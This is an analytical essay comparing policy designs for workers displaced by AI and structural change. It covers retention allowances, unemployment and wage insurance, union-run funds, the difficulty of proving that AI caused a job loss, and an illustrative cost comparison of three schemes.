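### Plans that keep workers with their employer

IG Metall, Germany's largest industrial union, published *That's why we need the Transformation Short-Time Work Allowance* in 2019, as carmakers were switching to electric vehicles. A firm would qualify for the allowance if technological or other structural change temporarily reduced its work and gave its staff new tasks. Workers would train during the lost hours, and management and the works council would choose the courses together. The employment agency would fund the allowance from its own budget.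 The proposal does not specify a benefit rate, time limit or cost.

Germany's 2024 training allowance serves much the same purpose without requiring a loss of work. Neither helps workers whose employer no longer needs them.

The Trades Union Congress (TUC), the federation of British unions, set out its plan in *Beyond furlough* in 2021, shortly before furlough closed. Workers would receive at least 80% of normal pay for the hours they lost, up to a cap, and never less than the minimum wage for their usual hours. Support would last six months, or longer in exceptional circumstances. Anyone working less than a set share of normal hours would be entitled to free training.

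The conditions are strict. Employers would need their staff's agreement and could not pay dividends while on the scheme. Within three months they might also have to produce a plan to pay everyone a living wage, end zero-hours contracts and limit top pay to 20 times the lowest. Slovenia's law has some similar conditions and few users, so these rules would probably keep many employers away.

The TUC wants restructuring to count as a reason for lost work, including restructuring caused by new technology. This makes it hard to tell which jobs have a future. The TUC suggests employers could show confidence in a job by continuing to pay towards it, but would limit their share to national insurance and pension contributions. It also suggests the government could refund those contributions to firms that train their staff, which would leave those firms with no cost.

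Its other safeguard is that workers must agree to the pay cut, which they are unlikely to do unless they have no alternative. This guards against misuse by an employer with plenty of orders, but not when workers would otherwise be made redundant, because a clerk would sensibly choose six months on 80% of pay even if the job had no chance of returning.

The TUC gives no cost estimate. It cites research for the European Commission which found that spending on short-time work replaces unemployment benefits that governments would otherwise have paid. But the TUC itself put British unemployment support at about 14% of average wages after a cut planned for that autumn, so furlough at 80% of wages would cost nearly six times as much as the benefit it replaced.

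Some of the savings the TUC describes also depend on the job returning. It cites an estimate that losing an employee on £25,000 costs a business around £30,000, but an insurer that never replaces a departing clerk avoids most of that cost. If the job doesn't return, the employer would still have to pay redundancy later, which averages about £10,600 for private employers.

The economists Bernard Casey and Ken Mayhew doubt that Britain needs a permanent scheme. HMRC built furlough in four weeks in 2020 and still has the payroll records that made this possible, which gives their view some support. The best counterargument is that rules written in advance could include safeguards Britain lacked in 2020, such as fines for careless claims, but a government could keep such rules ready without opening a scheme.

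Anthropic, the maker of Claude, proposes a different kind of retention payment in its *Economic Policy Framework* (2026). Companies that adopt AI would get tax credits over several years if they kept their workers and moved them into substantially different roles. Anthropic sells the technology that may displace these workers, so it has a commercial interest in which remedies governments choose.

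Requiring a new role for the worker avoids paying a clerk to wait for work that no longer exists. But large employers often move staff between roles, and many would claim the credit for moves they had already planned. Anthropic acknowledges that such incentives can prop up unproductive firms and attract fraud. It gives no cost estimate for the credit or any of its other proposals.

### Shorter hours at full pay

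A shorter working week is the closest thing to permanent short-time work. In the newsletter article *A 4-Day Workweek, Medicare for All* (2026), Scott Santens proposes a tax on automation that companies could avoid by sharing their gains through a four-day, 32-hour week at full pay, lower prices, or a dividend for the people they displace. He draws on *The AI Layoff Trap*, a paper by Brett Hemenway Falk and Gerry Tsoukalas in which companies are caught in a race to automate that none can stop alone.

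The tax would have to be large. Suppose AI cuts the work by a fifth in an office of 100 people who each earn $4,000 a month. Dismissing 20 people saves $80,000 a month, whereas a four-day week at full pay saves nothing. The employer would choose the shorter week only if the tax on the dismissals came close to $80,000 a month.

If AI had cut the work by only a tenth, the office would need 3,600 hours of work a week. Its staff would work only 3,200 on a four-day week, so it would have to hire 12 or 13 more people. That could help graduates find jobs, but the employer would pay for it and might respond by automating more.

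### Plans that support the worker

Most American proposals start with unemployment insurance. The Economic Policy Institute's *A pro-worker AI policy playbook* (Mary Beech, October 2026) proposes raising benefits, paying them for longer, and making eligibility wider and more uniform. These changes would help people who lose a job for any reason, not only because of AI.

Beech also wants employers to have incentives to help workers get benefits. Experience rating charges employers more when their former staff claim benefits, which gives employers a reason to dispute claims but also discourages layoffs. A government could keep the charge and make it harder for employers to contest claims.

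The *AI disruption plan* from Third Way, a centre-left think tank, would create a national minimum benefit and automatically increase support when layoffs surged. It would add federal wage insurance, the design with the strongest evidence so far, mainly for mid- or late-career workers.

*AI is New. The Challenge of Mass Unemployment Isn't* (2026), by the National Employment Law Project (NELP), argues for reforming unemployment insurance before the next crisis. In 2020 new claims rose from 211,000 a week to 6.6 million, nearly ten times the previous record. By then it was too late to redesign the system, so Congress added three temporary programmes to cover more people, pay them for longer and replace more of their income. NELP warns against adding another layer to the system for AI.

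The Washington Center for Equitable Growth, a research organisation, agrees on the urgency but wants more than unemployment insurance. Its *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation*, from November 2026, argues that uncertainty about the pace and scale of job loss is no excuse for failing to help workers now. *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era*, also from Equitable Growth, points out that unemployment insurance was never meant for large, prolonged disruptions or for retraining. A displaced clerk with longer benefits would have more time but would still need a new occupation.

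Some plans create new insurance instead. In *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era*, Robert Litan proposes transition insurance for workers displaced by AI. He had recommended wage insurance in an earlier Brookings article during the Obama presidency. Whether such insurance is affordable depends heavily on how long displaced people stay out of work.

*Resilient by Design* (Marinescu 2025) proposes AI Adjustment Insurance, which would give workers displaced by AI longer unemployment benefits, retraining and wage insurance. If joblessness became widespread and lasting, the policy would shift toward an income guarantee. A government would therefore not need to predict how severe the disruption would be, but it would have to decide which workers AI had displaced.

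### Unemployment insurance run by unions

*Solidarity Insurance for AI* (Hertel-Fernandez, 2026) proposes letting unions and other certified worker organisations run their own unemployment funds alongside the states' systems, with workers free to choose either. The funds would pay benefits, help people find jobs and arrange retraining. Employers, workers and the federal government would all contribute, whereas in most states only employers now contribute to unemployment insurance. A fund could also charge its members more for extra services.

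Hertel-Fernandez intends the funds to rebuild unions as well as support the unemployed. Union membership has fallen from about a third of American workers in the 1950s to a tenth. In a poll for the Center for Shared AI Prosperity, which published the article, at least half of voters supported the idea after hearing arguments for and against it.

The funds would be hardest to set up where AI is most likely to displace people. Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026) reports that just under 6% of private-sector workers belong to unions, and that membership is lowest in the jobs most exposed to AI. A new fund for claims clerks would start with few members and little experience of paying benefits.

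Like a Swedish job security council, a fund for a single occupation could struggle to pay benefits during a sudden wave of layoffs. Hertel-Fernandez would reduce this risk by having the state transfer enough money to cover the benefits of workers who choose a union fund. The state would still carry most of the insurance risk, and the union would mainly provide the service. That division may be sensible, but union funds don't solve the problem of paying for mass layoffs.

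### Proving that AI caused a job loss

Any scheme reserved for AI job losses needs someone to decide which losses qualify. According to Brookings, the trackers of AI job losses all rely on indirect signs, such as layoffs in exposed occupations, and have no direct evidence that AI was the main cause. A benefits office judging a claim from one redundancy letter would have even less evidence.

Bills in Congress and several states would require employers to disclose layoffs related to AI. Those reports would be useful for research but unreliable for deciding who qualifies for benefits. If workers laid off because of AI were entitled to more money, an employer could attribute a layoff to AI to help them at no cost to itself. Employers would instead attribute layoffs to weak sales if AI layoffs brought a tax, as some bills in New York propose for companies that replace workers.

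An employer's own use of AI is also the wrong test for many workers. A translation agency that never bought AI software may still have to close because its clients did. To cover its staff, officials would have to investigate its clients as well.

Even fairly accurate officials would make many mistakes when investigating whether AI caused a job loss. Suppose 100,000 people lose their jobs, 30,000 of them because of AI, and officials judge each case correctly 80% of the time. They would approve 24,000 of the people who lost their jobs to AI and turn away 6,000. They would also approve 14,000 people who lost their jobs for other reasons, more than a third of everyone approved. Excluding the remaining 56,000 would save money, but they would go without help that equally unlucky neighbours received.

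The Economic Policy Institute says the difficulties of a separate programme for AI job loss include eligibility and the need for Congress to keep renewing it. Trade Adjustment Assistance had both problems, and Congress let it lapse in 2022.

Anthropic uses the unemployment rate as the main trigger, which avoids having to determine what caused the job losses. It recommends wage insurance and retention credits at about 5% unemployment, longer unemployment benefits at about 10%, and wider income support if unemployment passes its historical peaks. With unemployment at 4% in November 2026, the stronger measures would be far from taking effect, even for a town whose main insurer had just dismissed its clerks.

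A local trigger would help that town sooner. California's tracker already sorts unemployment claims by occupation and region, and a state could extend benefits wherever claims in an occupation rose sharply, without having to determine the cause. Some people who lost their jobs in an ordinary slump would get extra weeks of benefits, but they would also be looking for work in a place where many others had just lost the same kind of job.

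### People never hired and the speed of payment

Neither retention schemes nor wage insurance can help people who have never been hired. Ordinary unemployment insurance also excludes most new entrants. Equitable Growth calls this a clearly identifiable problem that governments should fix before the next disruption.

PERI's *Solidarity Insurance*, a longer report on the union-run funds, proposes extending benefits to new entrants, people returning to work and independent contractors. Anthropic proposes monthly payments to people who cannot find a first job after a documented search, but only once unemployment reaches around 10%. Unemployment is now 4%, and young people in exposed occupations are already struggling. Anthropic also proposes giving young adults investment accounts straight away, though it concedes that these grow too slowly to help with near-term job losses.

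How quickly a plan could start depends on how much of it an existing office could run. Many American states still use old unemployment systems that struggled in 2020, took months to introduce emergency extensions and made billions of dollars of improper payments. Wage insurance is less urgent, because nobody needs it until they have found a new job.

| Plan | Must the state prove that AI caused the loss? | Does it reach people never hired? | Could existing systems pay within weeks? |
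|---|---|---|---|
| IG Metall's allowance | No, but the firm must show structural change | No | Yes, through the employment agency |
| TUC's permanent scheme | No, only a loss of work | No | Probably, using payroll records |
| Anthropic's retention credits | No loss to explain, but the firm must be adopting AI | No | Unlikely if firms claim through tax returns |
| Better unemployment insurance (Economic Policy Institute, Third Way) | No | Only if the wider rules include them | Yes in normal times, less reliably in a surge |
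| AI Adjustment Insurance (Marinescu) | Yes | Not as displaced workers | Only after a decision on the cause |
| Union-run funds (Hertel-Fernandez) | No | Yes, with PERI's wider rules | Not until the funds exist |

### What three designs would cost

Suppose 100,000 clerks who each earn 3,000 a month permanently lose their work on the same day. This comparison covers public spending over the next 24 months, excluding taxes, social contributions and administrative costs. The figures are illustrative.

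- **Furlough** pays 80% of normal pay, or 2,400 a month, for up to a year.
- **A transfer company** provides 60%, or 1,800 a month, for up to a year at public expense. The state also spends 2,500 per person on advice and training, and the old employer matches it.
- **Unemployment benefit with wage insurance** pays 1,800 a month to people without work. New jobs pay 2,400, so wage insurance then adds half the gap, or 300 a month, until the 24 months are over.

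Anyone still without work when furlough or the transfer company ends gets the same 1,800 a month. Only people in the last scheme get wage insurance. In every scheme, a tenth of the people who still need a job find one each month.

On these assumptions, the average person spends

(1 − 0.9²⁴) / 0.1 ≈ 9.2 months

without a new job, about 7.2 of them in the first year. Unemployment benefit therefore costs about 16,600 per person (9.2 × 1,800). Wage insurance for the other 14.8 months adds 4,400, which brings the total to 21,000 per person, or 2.10 billion for everyone. The same method gives 2.09 billion for furlough and 1.91 billion for the transfer company.

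The table changes one or two assumptions at a time. Amounts are in billions.

| Assumptions | Furlough | Transfer company | Benefit plus wage insurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone finds work at the same rate, 10% a month | 2.09 | **1.91** | 2.10 |
| Furloughed workers find jobs at 5% a month until furlough ends | 2.90 | **1.91** | 2.10 |
| The same, and wage insurance raises the rate to 13% | 2.90 | 1.91 | **1.83** |
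| Everyone at 10%, but unemployment benefit is only 900 a month | 1.90 | 1.72 | **1.27** |
| Everyone at 10%, but the state also pays the old employer's share of the transfer company | **2.09** | 2.59 | 2.10 |

The ranking depends most on how quickly people find work. If they find it equally quickly under both schemes, furlough costs slightly less than benefit plus wage insurance. If they find it half as quickly under furlough, furlough costs 800 million more. Furlough could plausibly slow people down this way when an employer tells staff the work may return, but in East Germany short-time workers found full-time jobs about as often as the unemployed, which is a reason not to assume it will.

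Wage insurance becomes the cheapest design once it raises the monthly chance of finding a job from 10% to just over 12%. At 13%, the average worker spends 1.8 fewer months out of work than at 10%. That isn't an extreme assumption, since the American study found a reduction of nearly four months over four years, but the effect might be smaller in a scheme this large.

A low unemployment benefit also makes wage insurance the cheapest option, but the state then saves money by shifting part of the cost to the displaced clerks. Those without work have to live on 900 a month instead of 1,800.

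The transfer company's low cost in the first row likewise depends on the old employer paying a share. The last row assumes that the employer tops up workers' income to 80% of normal pay, at a cost of about 680 million including its share of the advice and training. If the employer could not afford that, the state would have to pay or the workers would receive less.

The comparison also favours furlough by assuming that all 100,000 jobs are really disappearing. If employers claimed a full year of furlough for another 50,000 jobs that were never at risk, the cost would rise by 1.44 billion.

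### Government commitments

In the spring of 2026 President Trump asked the Labor Department to review federal retraining programmes, but the review does not commit the government to paying displaced workers. Pierre Yared, the acting chairman of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, said in The New York Times' *The Federal Safety Net Isn't Ready for Artificial Intelligence* that the government wanted to minimise temporary disruption but had to avoid hampering innovation.

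A bill introduced in Congress by September would tax AI use and fund jobs in housing construction, infrastructure, child care and elder care if AI caused mass unemployment. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes it as a tax on tokens, the small units of text that AI models process. Public jobs could go to graduates who had never been hired. But building projects and care services take longer to organise than payments, so people would still need an income while they waited.

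American states have done more, though mostly through rules and studies. Brookings reports that Illinois has banned using AI in place of community college teachers and mental health professionals. Legislators in New Jersey have introduced bills for a right to retraining, and New York's governor has announced a commission on protecting workers' economic security.

A new nonprofit, RAISE US, has the largest sum already available for trials. It is starting with more than $500 million and will work first with Arkansas, Connecticut, Maryland and Utah, according to *AI is plowing through the workplace* (Boak, 2026). Its partners include large employers and AI companies, among them Anthropic and Microsoft. Its chief executive, former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo, said in Masters of Scale's *A bipartisan fight for workers in the age of AI* that governors need outside help to take the risk of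 running such trials. She said they might try wage top-ups and tax incentives for retraining staff, for example.

That money could pay for useful experiments, especially if states chose participants at random and followed them for several years, but it could not support workers through a large wave of job losses. If the amounts in the cost comparison were dollars, $500 million would cover about a quarter of the transfer company's cost for 100,000 people.
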